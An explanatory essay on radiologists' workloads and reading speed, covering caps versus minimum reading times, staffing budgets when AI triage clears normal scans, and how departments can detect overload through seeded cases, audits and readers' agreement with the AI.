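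Other opponents, including radiologists who have studied fatigue and errors, made a more careful argument in 2022. They accept that accuracy must fall at some speed, workload or shift length, but they argue that any mandatory limit would be arbitrary because no study has found where this happens.

But a department can't avoid having a number, because its staffing already determines how many cases each reader must complete. No study has shown that this number is safe either. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to write 19 or 26 into law, but it doesn't justify assuming that present workloads are better than slightly lower ones.

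The opponents also argue that readers differ too much for one limit to suit them all. They note that 10 of the 32 fellows in Patel and Pizzitola's study of night work made fewer errors at night than by day, but chance could easily produce that split. The broader point is still reasonable, since reading times vary a great deal between radiologists.

They would prefer to measure how each radiologist's accuracy changes with speed and set workloads accordingly. But distinguishing a 10% miss rate from a 15% one would take around 80 working days per radiologist, because each would have to do all the reading that the experiment outlined earlier would share among 20. By then the radiologist might have become more skilled, or the department might have changed its software.

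### Scans that nobody has read

The strongest objection to a cap is that it does not reduce the number of patients who need scans. Suppose 100 scans arrive each day and five radiologists read 20 each. If the department caps each radiologist at 18 and hires nobody, ten scans go unread every day. After 180 working days, the backlog is 1,800 scans, which would take the five radiologists 20 working days to clear, so a patient scanned at that point would wait about four weeks for a report.

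Under NHS England guidance, no examination should wait more than four weeks for a report, according to the Society of Radiographers' *New diagnostic imaging reporting TAT guidance*. The department would need 11% more reading shifts to avoid the backlog. That may be difficult in Britain, where the Royal College of Radiologists' *2025 clinical radiology workforce census report* put the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%.

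Waits can also lengthen without a cap. For US Medicare outpatients, the time from scan to interpretation rose 27% between 2023 and 2024, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026).

Lowering the cap from 20 to 18 lengthens the wait but might reduce misses per case by about 5%, based on the rough estimate from shift volumes, or by 23% under the m^f rule with a starting miss rate of 10%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which scans are delayed. A four-week delay may not matter for a routine check on a harmless cyst but could matter a great deal for an undiagnosed cancer.

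The opponents also point out that a cap on reading speed conflicts with a limit on working hours, because reading the same list more slowly makes the day longer. A department can have both only if it hires more readers or finds another way to reduce the list.

### One second per image

Opponents of limits have also estimated how long American radiologists spend on each CT image. They assume an output of 14,000 RVUs a year, in the middle of the range they cite for private practice, or 63 per working day. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis counts for 1.82 RVUs, so a radiologist would need to read about 34 a day. If each scan has 679 images, a seven-hour day allows 1.1 seconds per image, or 0.86 seconds with 90 minutes set aside for calls, breaks and meetings.

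The result seems realistic for usual practice. In Britain, reading a CT scan of one body part takes an average of 15 minutes during office hours. At that pace, a radiologist would spend about 1.3 seconds per image on a scan with 679 images. Radiologists often skip some of the versions of the images that the scanner produces, which leaves more time for each image they do view.

The opponents then argue that less than a second per image is the current standard of care, and so can't be negligent. Common practice may be a good defence in court, but it doesn't show that the pace is safe. The calculation derives reading time from radiologists' expected workload, so if employers doubled the workload, the calculation would halve the standard reading time. Reading 200 slides a day was once usual in some cytology laboratories, but Congress did not accept that as a reason to allow it.

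A legal minimum time per image would make no sense either, because it would require five times as much reading time whenever a scanner used one-millimetre slices instead of five-millimetre ones.

### The lawsuit over 6 minutes 27 seconds

The number of seconds spent on each image became a legal issue after a 64-year-old Florida man on blood thinners hit his head on a filing cabinet. A radiologist read CT scans of his head and neck and reported bleeding under the scalp, but allegedly missed bleeding around the brain. The hospital sent him home, and he later died of massive bleeding inside the skull.

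During settlement talks, the family's lawyer obtained a record of the radiologist's keystrokes, which showed that the radiologist had viewed 691 images in 6 minutes 27 seconds, or 0.56 seconds per image. The lawyer argued that this was careless and used the figure to negotiate a larger settlement. The case settled for $2 million, according to the ACR Bulletin (2020), so no jury decided whether the reading was too fast.

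Some lawsuits, sometimes called "reckless reading" claims, blame a missed finding on too little viewing time. A short viewing time is weak evidence on its own. Suppose a radiologist reads half of all scans of a given type in under seven minutes, and speed has no effect on errors. About half of the missed findings will still be in those faster reads, so a lawyer who checks the viewing time only after a miss will often find a short one.

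A better test would compare the time spent on the disputed scan with the same radiologist's times for similar scans. If the radiologist usually took 12 minutes and spent six on this one at the end of an overloaded shift, haste would be a more plausible explanation for the missed bleeding. Even then, no one could tell from the record whether the radiologist would have found it with six more minutes.

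In the same article, Michael Raskin, a radiologist and lawyer, noted that American courts have mostly allowed professional guidelines as relevant evidence, but not as a definition of the legal standard. Lawyers could therefore use a published minimum reading time to challenge any faster reading, even of a simple scan that needed less time. Radiologists might respond by keeping scans open longer to protect themselves, which would increase recorded reading times without necessarily improving the search.

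### What happened when hospitals limited residents' hours

American hospitals have already tried a fixed limit on doctors' work. New York limited residents to an average of 80 hours a week in 1989, after the death of a young patient, Libby Zion, led to a malpractice case over residents' supervision and working hours. Bertrand Bell, who led the New York commission, later wrote that the 80-hour figure came from informal reasoning "on my porch". Similar national rules followed in 2003, and Yee (2010) explained in *IOM pushes stricter regulations for resident hours* that they also required one day off in seven.

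Shorter hours improved residents' sleep and quality of life, but a pooled analysis found no consistent improvement in patient safety. This doesn't show that tired doctors work as well as rested ones, because when residents go home earlier, patients pass between doctors more often and someone has to do the remaining work.

A trial that Christopher Landrigan and colleagues published in 2020 shows how a fixed limit on shift length can go wrong. Six children's intensive care units tried schedules with and without shifts of 24 hours or more. Residents made about 50% more serious errors on the schedule without the long shifts, but each was responsible for more patients, 8.8 on average compared with 6.7. After the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter shifts no longer appeared to increase errors. A radiology department that shortens shifts without adding readers could have the same problem.

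### What happened when clinics set a minimum time for colonoscopy

Colonoscopy is a closer comparison for a minimum time. The doctor pushes a camera to the far end of the bowel, then looks for polyps while slowly withdrawing it. In 2006, Robert Barclay and colleagues reported on 12 doctors in one practice. When the doctors removed no polyps, their average withdrawal times ranged from 3.1 to 16.8 minutes. Those who averaged at least six minutes found cancers or precancerous growths in 28.3% of patients, compared with 11.8% for the faster doctors.

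That compared different doctors, so the slower ones might have been more careful. Barclay's group then introduced an eight-minute minimum and a protocol for careful inspection. In 2008, they reported that the share of patients found to have such growths had risen from 23.5% to 34.7%. The gain was large, but the study could not separate the effect of the extra time from that of the protocol, or of knowing that colleagues were measuring the results.

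Another hospital saw no such benefit. Mandeep Sawhney and colleagues, also in 2008, described a seven-minute minimum that covered 42 doctors and nearly 24,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations that met the minimum rose from 65% to almost 100%, but the number of polyps found per examination did not increase. The possible gain was limited because most examinations already met the minimum when the policy began. Some doctors may also have slowed down without looking more carefully.

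In a more recent randomised trial in China, Shengbing Zhao and colleagues found precancerous polyps in 36.6% of patients when doctors spent at least nine minutes inspecting and in 27.1% when they spent at least six. In 2024, American gastroenterology societies raised the average inspection time they recommend for normal examinations from six minutes to eight. This average applies across a doctor's examinations and is not a minimum for each patient. The societies also set a target for how often doctors find precancerous polyps.

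A minimum time probably suits colonoscopy better than radiology. A doctor who withdraws the camera slowly has more chances to see behind folds in the bowel, whereas a scan can stay open while the radiologist looks elsewhere. Colonoscopies also vary less than the scans on a hospital worklist. And because polyps are common, a clinic can soon check whether slower doctors find more of them.

### Using a cap as a signal

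For most radiology departments, a flexible cap on weighted cases looks better than a time floor. Readers can still decide how to divide their time among cases, but they do not have to read faster every time demand rises. When someone reaches the cap, the department moves routine scans to a colleague or to the next day, while urgent scans go ahead. The department should decide in advance which scans can wait, so that a tired reader does not have to argue for postponing each one.

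A daily cap on cases per reader works only if it is above average demand. Suppose the cap is 40 cases and demand averages 36 per reader. After a day with 44 cases, four wait until the next day, and a quieter day soon clears them. If demand averages 42, two cases per reader are left over on a typical day and the backlog keeps growing. The department must then add readers, reduce the number of scans or accept a higher cap, which gives readers less time for each case.

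## Calculating the time budget

To set a cap or plan staffing, a department needs to know how many minutes its cases require. With AI triage, it can work this out in six steps:

1. Before triage begins, measure how long readers take on each kind of case.
2. Run the AI without acting on its results, to see how many cases of each kind it would remove.
3. Add up the reading time for the cases that would remain.
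4. Add time for checking the AI's output, auditing some of the cleared cases, and any interruptions and breaks that the other figures leave out.
5. Divide the total by one reader's net reading minutes.
6. Round up to a whole number of readers.

### An invented service with ten readers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten readers work eight-hour shifts. Each spends 90 minutes on breaks, calls and meetings, which leaves 390 minutes for reading. The service receives 1,000 cases a day, and its AI clears 500 of the simple ones.

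| | Cases | Minutes per case | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before triage** | | | |
| Simple | 800 | 3 | 2,400 |
| Complex | 200 | 7.5 | 1,500 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 3.9 | 3,900 |
| **After triage** | | | |
| Simple | 300 | 3 | 900 |
| Complex | 200 | 7.5 | 1,500 |
| All remaining cases | 500 | 4.8 | 2,400 |
| Checking the AI's output | 500 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Auditing 5% of cleared cases | 25 | 3 | 75 |
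| Total | | | 2,725 |

Triage removes half the cases but only 38% of the work, so the average time per case rises from 3.9 minutes to 4.8. If a manager halves the staff to match the number of cases, the five remaining readers have 1,950 minutes for 2,400 minutes of reading, or 81% of what they need. By the m^f rule, a 10% miss rate would rise to about 15%.

That calculation assumes the AI adds no work for the readers. If the five readers must also check its output and audit cleared cases, they have 1,625 minutes left for reading. That is 68% of the time they need, and the predicted miss rate is 21%.

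Dividing 2,725 by 390 gives 6.99, so the service needs seven readers. Each would handle about 75 cases a day, including audits, compared with 100 before triage. If the service kept its old cap of 100, a manager could still roster as few as five readers.

The same shortfall can arise without any staff cuts. Suppose the service keeps all ten readers and its intake doubles to 2,000 cases a day, of which the AI clears 1,000. Each reader still has 100 cases to read, but the remaining cases need 4,800 minutes in total and the readers have 3,900, again 81% of the time required. With checks and audits included, the service would need 14 readers. The original ten could handle only about 43% more cases than before.

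### Measuring reading times

Radiology departments can take reading times from the timestamps in their reporting systems. *Measuring and managing radiologist workload* (MacDonald, Cowan and colleagues, 2013) did this at a teaching hospital in Christchurch, New Zealand, as part of a staffing calculation much like the one above. *Development of a local relative value unit* (Dora, Torres and colleagues, 2016) analysed 42,382 CT scans at a hospital in southern Brazil. The table compares the average times from both studies, in minutes, with Sexauer and Bestler's estimates from Basel.

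| Examination | Christchurch | Southern Brazil | Basel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain X-ray | 3.4 | – | – |
| Ultrasound | 4.9 | – | – |
| MRI | 18.3 | – | – |
| CT, all types | 15.1 | – | 16.6 |
| CT of the head (in Brazil, central nervous system) | – | 7.0 | 16.1 |
| CT of the chest | – | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| CT of the abdomen | – | 17.1 | 17.9 |
| CT of the wrist | – | – | 8.8 |
| CT for multiple injuries | – | – | 39.2 |

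Chest and abdomen times were similar in Brazil and Basel, but head scans took more than twice as long in Basel. The Basel figure combines simple head scans with the longer series that doctors order for suspected strokes, which may explain part of the difference. A department that used another hospital's head CT time could therefore misjudge its own by a factor of two.

Reading times also depend on when people work. In the Royal College of Radiologists' East Midlands records, a CT scan of one body part took 15 minutes in office hours and 10 minutes outside them. A department should therefore time its readers in the conditions the budget will cover. Even then, it learns only their current speed, which may already be too fast.

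Raw timestamps can give very inaccurate reading times. For head CTs in Basel, the raw mean was 27.2 minutes and the raw median 8.9. Some radiologists had left reports open during interruptions, and others had saved them early and finished later. Sexauer and Bestler used a statistical model to separate ordinary reading times from these distorted ones, and got a mean of 16.1 minutes. As a check, two radiologists timed themselves on 135 head CTs, leaving out interruptions, and averaged 14.9 minutes. The corrected mean was much closer to this average than either raw figure was, although both radiologists were fairly junior and may have been slower than their colleagues.

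A simpler method is to discard implausibly long times. In *Measuring and managing radiologist workload*, a companion paper to the Christchurch staffing study, Cowan, MacDonald and Floyd (2013) mostly discarded times above 10 minutes for X-rays, 30 for ultrasound and 60 for CT and MRI. This removed 9.5% of the times. They then took the median for each type of examination, which was 1 minute 38 seconds for a single-view chest X-ray. In *Measurement of radiologist reporting times*, Cowan and Floyd (2023) still prefer medians from a department's own system to published tables, but warn that medians understate the total time a reporting session takes.

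To estimate total reading time, a department should multiply the number of cases by the mean time per case, after removing obvious recording errors. Using the median instead could make the budget too small. For example, abdominal CTs in Brazil took an average of 17.1 minutes to read, with a standard deviation of 14.6 minutes. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, a common pattern in which a few cases take very long, the median would be about 13 minutes, and a budget based on it would be 24% too small.

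### Dividing cases into useful kinds

Scan type alone may be too broad a category. Health Imaging described a study of MRI scans of the lower spine in which more severe disease predicted longer reporting times. Scans with findings also take longer to read, as Obaro and colleagues noted of CT scans of the colon. An AI that clears normal scans will therefore tend to remove the quickest scans of each type.

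In the invented service, suppose the 500 cleared cases used to take two minutes each, not three. The other 300 simple cases must then have averaged about 4.7 minutes for the overall average to be three. Triage would save only 1,000 minutes instead of 1,500, and the service would need nine readers instead of seven. To avoid overestimating the savings, a department can run the AI in the background for a few weeks and time the cases it would clear separately from the rest.

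Forsberg, Rosipko and Sunshine (2017), in *Radiologists' Variation of Time to Read Across Different Procedure Types*, found that only 12 of 46 radiologists ranked consistently for speed across examination types. Someone who reads simple cases quickly may be slow with the complex ones that remain after triage, so past overall speed is a poor guide to how many of those cases each person can read.

Dora and colleagues also compared their measured times with American relative value units. Of their 17 categories of CT scan, the slowest took more than four times as long as the fastest, but the units had almost no correlation with the measured times (r = 0.05). With only 17 categories, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, which would still account for only a quarter of the variation in time. The units may do better at separating X-rays from CT scans.

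In Sebro's study of one American hospital, according to Radiology Business, one radiologist could earn the same number of points as a colleague in the same subspecialty while working as little as 41% as long. If a manager gave both the same target, the colleague would have to work more than twice as long to meet it.

### Time lost to interruptions and other work

The invented readers spend 81% of their shift reading, which is unusually high. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology business intelligence for service planning and workforce modelling* (2020) puts reporting at perhaps only 40% of a typical diagnostic radiologist's planned time. In Christchurch, reporting took 35% of clinical hours.

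MacDonald and colleagues listed every clinical task, including procedures, meetings and teaching, and estimated the hours each took. Staff from the hospital's business unit watched the radiologists for two weeks, and the radiologists then agreed on some of the figures. Reporting took 900 hours a month. Checking images while patients were still being scanned took 212 hours, at 15 minutes per interruption, and informal discussions with other doctors took 261 hours. Together, the checks and discussions took more than half as much time as reporting.

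After adding leave, sickness, breaks and non-clinical work, the team calculated that the hospital needed 24.3 full-time radiologists, but it had funding for only 23. The hospital used the figures to plan its daily workload, and cut outpatient bookings or sent scans elsewhere when it was short of radiologist time. The number of unread scans at the end of the day fell and stayed lower. This suggests the method predicted output well, but the study did not measure whether radiologists missed fewer findings.

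Listing all the work also avoids a mistake in the simple calculation, which assumes that each reader's other duties stay the same when the staff shrinks. Suppose each of the ten invented readers spends 30 minutes on breaks and 60 on calls and meetings. If the total time for calls and meetings doesn't fall after triage, seven readers must share 600 minutes, or 86 minutes each. Each reader then has 364 minutes for reading, which leaves the group 175 minutes short, so the service would need eight readers.

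It would also have to employ more people than it needs on any one day. With Christchurch's allowances of 12% for annual leave and 2% for other absence, keeping seven readers at work would take about eight full-time posts, and keeping eight would take just over nine. Teaching reduces reading time further. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that a junior trainee might reduce a radiologist's reporting by a third, though it bases this on anecdotal evidence.

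Phone calls can take up much of a shift. Researchers who studied 63 hours of overnight neuroradiology at an academic hospital counted 8.7 calls an hour, which together took about 12 minutes of each hour (Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology report turn around time could use standardization*). A call can also slow the case it interrupts. In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation* (Drew, Williams and colleagues, 2018), 18 radiologists read a list of cases that included four difficult CT scans. About three minutes into reading two of these scans, the phone rang and a recorded voice asked for a quick opinion on another patient.

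The first call added more than two minutes to the interrupted scan, not counting the time spent on the other patient's images. Some of that time went on answering the phone and listening to the message, which a budget also has to cover. The researchers found no loss of accuracy, but with 18 radiologists and four scans they could have detected only a large one.

Observational studies can give larger figures. Radiology Business reported that interruptions lengthened reading by one minute for X-rays, two for ultrasound, six for CT and ten for MRI. These figures may overstate the delay interruptions cause, because a scan that takes longer to read for other reasons also leaves more time for interruptions.

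If each reader in the hypothetical service took ten calls a day and lost two extra minutes on each, net reading time would fall from 390 minutes to 370, and the service would need eight readers instead of seven. A department should not subtract this time if its measured reading times already include interruptions, as uncorrected timestamps do. It may also be able to recover some of the time by reducing interruptions. Banziger, McNeil and colleagues (2022), in *Simple changes to the reporting environment*, recorded far fewer interruptions after a hospital made simple changes to the area where radiologists reported CT scans.

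### Dividing a fixed amount of time among cases

Once a department knows how many minutes it has, it must decide how to divide them between flagged and cleared cases. Under the equal-marginal-benefit rule, it should move time from cleared cases to flagged ones as long as another minute would find more abnormalities among the flagged cases. It should stop when an extra minute would find as many abnormalities in one group as in the other.

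The rule is central to search theory, which the US Navy developed in the Second World War to find submarines. As *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2023) describes it, searchers put effort wherever the return is currently highest. This lowers the return there until other places are equally worthwhile, and searchers continue until the effort runs out.

For a kind of case i, let p_i be the prevalence, V_i the value of finding a target and τ_i the mean search time to find one. The earlier stopping formula gives the search time at which another minute is worth no more than it costs. Replacing that cost with a value, λ (lambda), that is the same for every kind of case gives

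t_i = τ_i ln(p_i V_i/λτ_i)

The department adjusts λ until the search times for all its cases add up to the time available. It gives no time to a kind of case if even the first minute is worth less than λ.

If flagged and cleared cases have the same τ and V, and both get some time, subtracting one equation from the other gives

t_flagged − t_cleared = τ ln(p_flagged/p_cleared)

Suppose the invented service decides to read its 500 cleared cases after all and has 3,000 minutes of search time for all 1,000 cases. For simplicity, assume τ is two minutes for every case. According to the AI, 4% of the flagged cases and 1% of the cleared ones are abnormal. Each flagged case should then get 2 × ln 4, or 2.8, more minutes of search time than each cleared case, which gives 4.4 minutes per flagged case and 1.6 per cleared case.

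The benefit depends on whether the AI is right about the cleared cases. The table shows how the expected number of misses changes with the true share of abnormal cases among those cleared, assuming that 4% of the flagged cases are abnormal, as the AI predicts.

| Cleared cases that are really abnormal | Misses with 3 minutes for every case | Misses with 4.4 minutes (flagged) and 1.6 (cleared) |
|---|---|---|
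| 1% | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 3% | 7.8 | 8.9 |

If the AI correctly predicts how common abnormalities are among cleared cases, the uneven split of reading time prevents about one miss a day. If they are twice as common as it predicts, the uneven split has no benefit, and if they are three times as common, giving every case equal time leads to fewer misses.

Hong (2026) makes the same point about search plans in general in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*. The rule gives the best chance of detection according to the searcher's beliefs, but if those beliefs are wrong, another plan can have a better true chance throughout the search. Hong also proves that the rule's true chance of detection approaches certainty as the search continues, even if the beliefs were wrong. Wrong probabilities therefore matter little when there is plenty of time,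 but a department is most likely to rely on the AI's probabilities when time is short.

The case for skipping cleared cases is stronger when the AI separates them more sharply from flagged cases. In PRAIM, the German breast-screening study, cancers were about 120 times as common among examinations not tagged normal as among those tagged normal. At that ratio, under the rule, cleared cases get no time until each flagged case has been searched for 4.8τ minutes, enough to find more than 99% of targets in the simple model. But the ratio includes only cancers that readers found.

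The rule also treats patients unequally. With the uneven split, readers miss 45% of abnormalities in the cleared group and 11% in the flagged group. A department may want to guarantee every patient a minimum chance of detection, even if that means finding fewer abnormalities overall.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of this table changes one assumption about the invented service.

| Changed assumption | Minutes needed | Readers before rounding | Readers |
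|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,725 | 6.99 | 7 |
| AI clears 600 cases, not 500 | 2,390 | 6.13 | 7 |
| Readers audit 10% of cleared cases, not 5% | 2,800 | 7.18 | 8 |
| Checking the AI takes 1 minute per case, not 0.5 | 2,975 | 7.63 | 8 |
| Complex cases take 9 minutes after triage, not 7.5 | 3,025 | 7.76 | 8 |
| AI clears 400 cases, not 500 | 3,060 | 7.85 | 8 |
| Cleared cases used to take 2 minutes, not 3 | 3,200 | 8.21 | 9 |
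| Readers have 320 net minutes, not 390 | 2,725 | 8.52 | 9 |

The time budget depends most on net reading time and on how long the cleared cases used to take to read. A department can measure both before it changes staffing. The audit rate matters much less. Doubling it adds only 75 minutes a day, but that still requires an eighth reader because seven had just five minutes to spare.

The time needed to check the AI is harder to predict because it depends on how many marks the AI makes. The detection software in *Interpretation time for screening mammography* placed a median of two marks per mammogram, but it left 22% unmarked and put 17 marks on one. A department should time these checks on a large, representative mix of cases.

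Several errors together can remove the whole saving. Suppose the AI clears 400 cases that used to take two minutes each, and checking its output takes a minute for each remaining case. The service then needs 3,740 minutes a day, or ten readers, the same number as before triage. This may help explain why only one in five British radiology departments told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI had reduced their workload.

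Even if every average is right, seven readers would probably be too few. If the numbers of simple and complex cases vary randomly from day to day, the time needed will typically be about 130 minutes above or below the average. With only five minutes to spare on an average day, seven readers would fall behind on nearly half of all days and have to hurry or leave cases for the next day. Eight readers would have 395 minutes to spare on an average day, enough to cover nearly all of this variation. If they used the spare time to read each case more slowly, the miss rate would fall from 10% to about 7% by the m^f rule, although the rule probably overstates the benefit of extra time.

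## Checking whether the budget is too tight

A time budget that was adequate when a department set it can become too tight within a few months. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography software tripled the share of examinations that the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. A budget based on the earlier share would have left readers far short of time.

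Error reports are a slow way to discover this. In Ivanovic and colleagues' department, the recorded error rate was 1.59 per 1,000 examinations on shifts of up to 26 and 2.58 on busier shifts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

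Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1.59 to 2.58 per 1,000 cases would take about 33,000 cases in each group. A department that reads 100 cases a day would need records from the 330 days before a change and the 330 days after it. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2.0 to 2.4 per 1,000, would take about 215,000 cases in each group. Many errors are discovered only when the patient has another scan, so the records for the most recent months are always incomplete.

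A check that uses seeded cases, which have known answers and sit unmarked in the ordinary worklist, needs far fewer cases. Telling a 90% detection rate from an 80% one, which is a doubling of the miss rate, takes about 200 abnormal seeded cases in each group. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 700 in each group.

### Seeding the worklist

Airports routinely use the inserted pictures of weapons described earlier, a method called threat image projection. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it in *One year later* to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

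Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million inserted threat images that 728 screeners saw over four years. Screeners who noticed more of them also did better in covert tests, where people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the checkpoint. But the scores overstated real detection, because screeners found a larger share of the inserted items than the 79% they found in covert tests. Some inserted images look artificial, and screeners may recognise ones they have seen before. Scores also became less useful for distinguishing good screeners from weaker ones as they rose towards 90%. A radiology department should therefore include subtle abnormalities among its seeded cases, replace the cases regularly, and use the results to compare periods, not to estimate how many real abnormalities its readers find.

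Judging a person takes many more seeded cases than judging a budget. If a score has consequences for someone, testing specialists recommend that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflect real differences between people. Reaching that level at the airport took an average of 214 images per screener. A radiologist who received one seeded case a week would need about four years to see that many.

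The best example in radiology is Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's (2013) mammography experiment on the low-prevalence effect, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 consenting radiologists. Each mammogram had an invented name and patient number, and the researchers blocked it from receiving an official report. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to report it as abnormal. None said they had recognised one beforehand.

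The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers in their ordinary work, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. When six of the radiologists later read the same cases in a test session, where half the mammograms showed cancer, they missed only 12%. The low-prevalence effect probably explains much of the difference. A test that readers know about can therefore show how well they are able to read but underestimate how much they miss on an ordinary day.

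Evans and colleagues suggested making seeding a routine audit, though they found it difficult to set up. In the invented service described earlier, seeding five abnormal cases a day among the 500 that people still read would provide 200 seeded cases in 40 working days. This would add about 24 minutes of reading a day and raise the share of abnormal cases only from 4% to 5%.

Seeding many more targets would change the behaviour that seeding is meant to measure. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked people who were not radiologists to search for targets in simple images. In one condition, they added enough extra targets to raise the prevalence from 4% to 44%, and told the participants they had done so. In the first experiment, participants took an average of 22.8 seconds to call an image empty, compared with 13.5 seconds without the extra targets. In the second,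 they found more targets but also raised more false alarms.

### Second readings and audits

A department can also have a second reader examine a random sample of cases without seeing the first report. This uses real patients and needs no invented records, but a random sample contains few abnormalities. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, so a second reader would have to read about 57,000 mammograms for the sample to include 200 cancers. Even in the invented service, where 4% of the remaining cases are abnormal, a sample with 200 abnormal cases would require 5,000 second readings, or about 400 hours of work.

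The second reader also needs enough time. In the earlier example, two equally good readers each miss 20% of abnormalities, and the second reading reveals a miss rate of only 16%. If a tighter budget raises both readers' miss rates to 30%, the second reading will reveal 21%, so the recorded rate will rise by only five percentage points while the true rate rises by ten.

An audit finds more misses per hour than random re-reading if it concentrates on cases that the AI rated as suspicious but the reader reported as normal, though it can't find an abnormality that both missed. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance describes something similar for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, where an expert settles each disagreement between the AI and the report. The guidance suggests starting before clinicians can see the AI's results, which would also give a baseline for the readers' misses.

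Cases that the AI clears and nobody reads need their own audit. Nash and colleagues warn that incident reports can't replace it, because staff report too few problems with medical devices. The invented service audits 25 cleared cases a day. If it finds no abnormal cases among the 300 it audits in 12 days, the true share of cleared cases that are abnormal could still be as high as 1%. The service would need to audit about 1,000 cases, over 40 working days, to tell reliably whether 2% of cleared cases are abnormal rather than the 1% that the AI predicts.

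The auditors may also miss abnormalities because they expect the cases to be normal. Mixing the audited cases into the ordinary worklist without a label should reduce these misses. Even a perfect audit of cleared cases would test only whether the AI clears the right ones, so it would not show whether readers have enough time for the remaining cases.

In cancer screening, some misses are eventually found as interval cancers. Manuel, Dall and Sharma (2012), in *False negative assessments*, reported 476 interval cancers among 220,522 women screened over seven years in Leeds, or about 68 a year. To detect a 20% rise in that rate, the programme would have to compare two periods of more than six years, with about 200,000 women screened in each. Not all interval cancers are misses, because some were invisible on the earlier mammogram.

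### Timing the complex cases

Reading times are available immediately, but an overall average can hide a problem. In the invented service, readers spend three minutes on each of 300 simple cases and 7.5 minutes on each of 200 complex ones, an average of 4.8 minutes. If the mix changes to 200 simple cases and 300 complex ones, and readers cope by spending only six minutes on each complex case, the average is still 4.8 minutes, although complex cases now get 20% less time. A 10% miss rate on those cases would rise to 16% under the m^f rule.

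A department should track reading times separately for each kind of case, and look at the slowest tenth of readings as well as the average, because hurried readers may give up the long, careful readings first. Shorter times don't prove that readers are searching less, since better software or fewer interruptions could also shorten them. Adding test cases with known findings to the normal workload can show whether detection has fallen too.

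### What agreement with the AI can mean

Readers who are short of time may accept the AI's answers without checking them. Their agreement with the AI will then rise, but it will also rise if the AI improves or if they learn when to trust it. If the AI is right in 99% of cases, a reader who never makes a mistake will agree with it 99% of the time, while one who accepts every answer unchecked will agree 100% of the time, a difference of one case in 100.

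Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tracked agreement in a simulation at two British hospital trusts. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement stayed at about 72% at one site, where the readers were mostly experienced and had time set aside. At the other, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to 83%. The readers there were trainees who did the sessions around clinical and on-call work.

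That is consistent with busy people relying more on AI, but eight readers are too few to show it. The sites differed in reader experience as well as workload, and no individual reader's agreement changed by more than chance could explain. The researchers, some of whom work for the company that makes the monitoring platform, acknowledge that they can't tell justified trust from overreliance because they did not know which of the AI's findings were correct.

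The Royal College of Radiologists recommends tracking how often readers disagree with the AI, and gives a rise from 3% to 8% as an example of a warning sign. Such a rise could mean the AI is failing. A department worried about hurried readers should be just as concerned by a fall of the same size, which could mean that readers are accepting the AI's output without checking it properly.

If readers disagree with the AI less often, the effect on accuracy depends on who is usually right when they disagree. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. A single reader's disagreement may be less reliable. In a study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements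 with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. Fewer disagreements could therefore mean that readers make fewer good corrections or fewer mistakes.

When readers almost always agree with the AI, a department can test whether they are still looking carefully. It mixes in old cases where the AI's answer is known to be wrong and counts how often readers correct it. If they correct most of these errors, near-total agreement on ordinary cases probably means that the AI is good. If they accept errors that they would have caught without the AI, they have stopped looking carefully enough.

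Radiologists can miss many more cancers when they read with an AI that has missed them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists detected a median of 71% of such cancers without AI and 39% with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the AI had missed cancers in 14 of the 60 test mammograms. On those 14, the average time that readers' eyes rested on each spot fell only from 0.56 seconds to 0.54. A department might not notice such a small change in its reading times, even though detection had nearly halved.

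Researchers can also introduce AI errors deliberately. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists reading the mammograms. In ordinary work, readers would soon learn to distrust an AI that made that many errors. Nobody should alter the AI's answer for a real patient, so deliberate errors should be added only to cases with invented identities.

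### Early signs and what to do

If a time budget is too tight, the signs will probably appear in the order shown in this table. The order is a judgment, since no study seems to have followed a department through all four signs.

| Sign | What else could explain it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Less time on complex cases | Better software, easier cases, fewer interruptions | Cut the number of cases per reader |
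| Fewer abnormal calls | Fewer abnormal cases, fewer false alarms | Move routine cases to another reader or day, and re-read a sample of recent normal reports |
| Fewer disagreements with the AI | A better AI, or readers who know it better | Test with seeded AI errors, and restore double reading if readers accept them |
| More addenda | More follow-up scans, or more willingness to report errors | Restore double reading, and re-read normal reports from the busiest shifts |

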